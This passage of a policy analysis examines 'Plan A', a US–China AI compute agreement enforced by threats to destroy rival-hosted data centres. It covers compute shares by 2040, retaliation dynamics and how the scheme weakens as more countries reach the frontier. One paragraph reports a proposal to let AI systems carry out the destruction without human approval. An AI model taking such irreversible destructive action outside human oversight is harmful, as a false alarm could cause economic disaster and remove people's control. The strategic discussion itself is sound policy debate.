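Plan A would address the overhang by destroying the chips added since the agreement if the agreement breaks down. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a related form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole dominance through AI.

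*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (TheZvi, 2026) quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres as convenient targets. TheZvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem, provided the economics work.

Threatening to destroy a cheater's data centres could allow an agreement between near equals that Gan's original threat would not. In the two-country example, a cheater that inspectors catch in time gets 1.0, because the two sides then race. If destroying its data centres cut that to zero, the minimum response window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.4, almost exactly the time available against a follower with equal compute that is six months behind.

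Carrying out the threat would also undo much of the levelling. Forethought reports that by 2040 the plan would give the United States 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Both would keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction, in their original proportions of 80% and 8%. Destroying the rest would return the US advantage over China from less than 2 to 1 to 10 to 1. The two countries would still have similar methods, because companies would have published their research. If the agreement failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a much stronger position than before, which Forethought considers a serious drawback.

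Governments might well choose not to destroy anything. As in nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation could stop China from destroying American data centres after the United States cheated, since China would then lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robotic industry that AI had made possible. The cheater might meanwhile have copied its best model elsewhere. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but would also turn a false alarm into an economic disaster.

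The arrangement becomes harder to maintain as more countries catch up. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's compute and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, so it could not stop China and Europe if they cheated together.
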